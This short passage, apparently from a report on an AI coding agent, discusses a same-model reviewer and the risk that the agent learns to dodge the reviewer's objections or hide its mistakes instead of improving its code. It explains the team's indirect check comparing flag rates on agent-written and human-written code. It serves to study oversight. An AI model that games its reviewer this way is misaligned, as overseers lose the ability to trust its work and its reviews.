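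The agent and the reviewer are still the same model, so the agent might learn to avoid the reviewer's objections without writing better code. The team has no direct way to measure this. Instead, it compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in the agent's code and in code written by people, and has so far found the two rates similar. A fall in the rate for the agent's code could mean that the code had improved or that the agent had learned to hide its mistakes.
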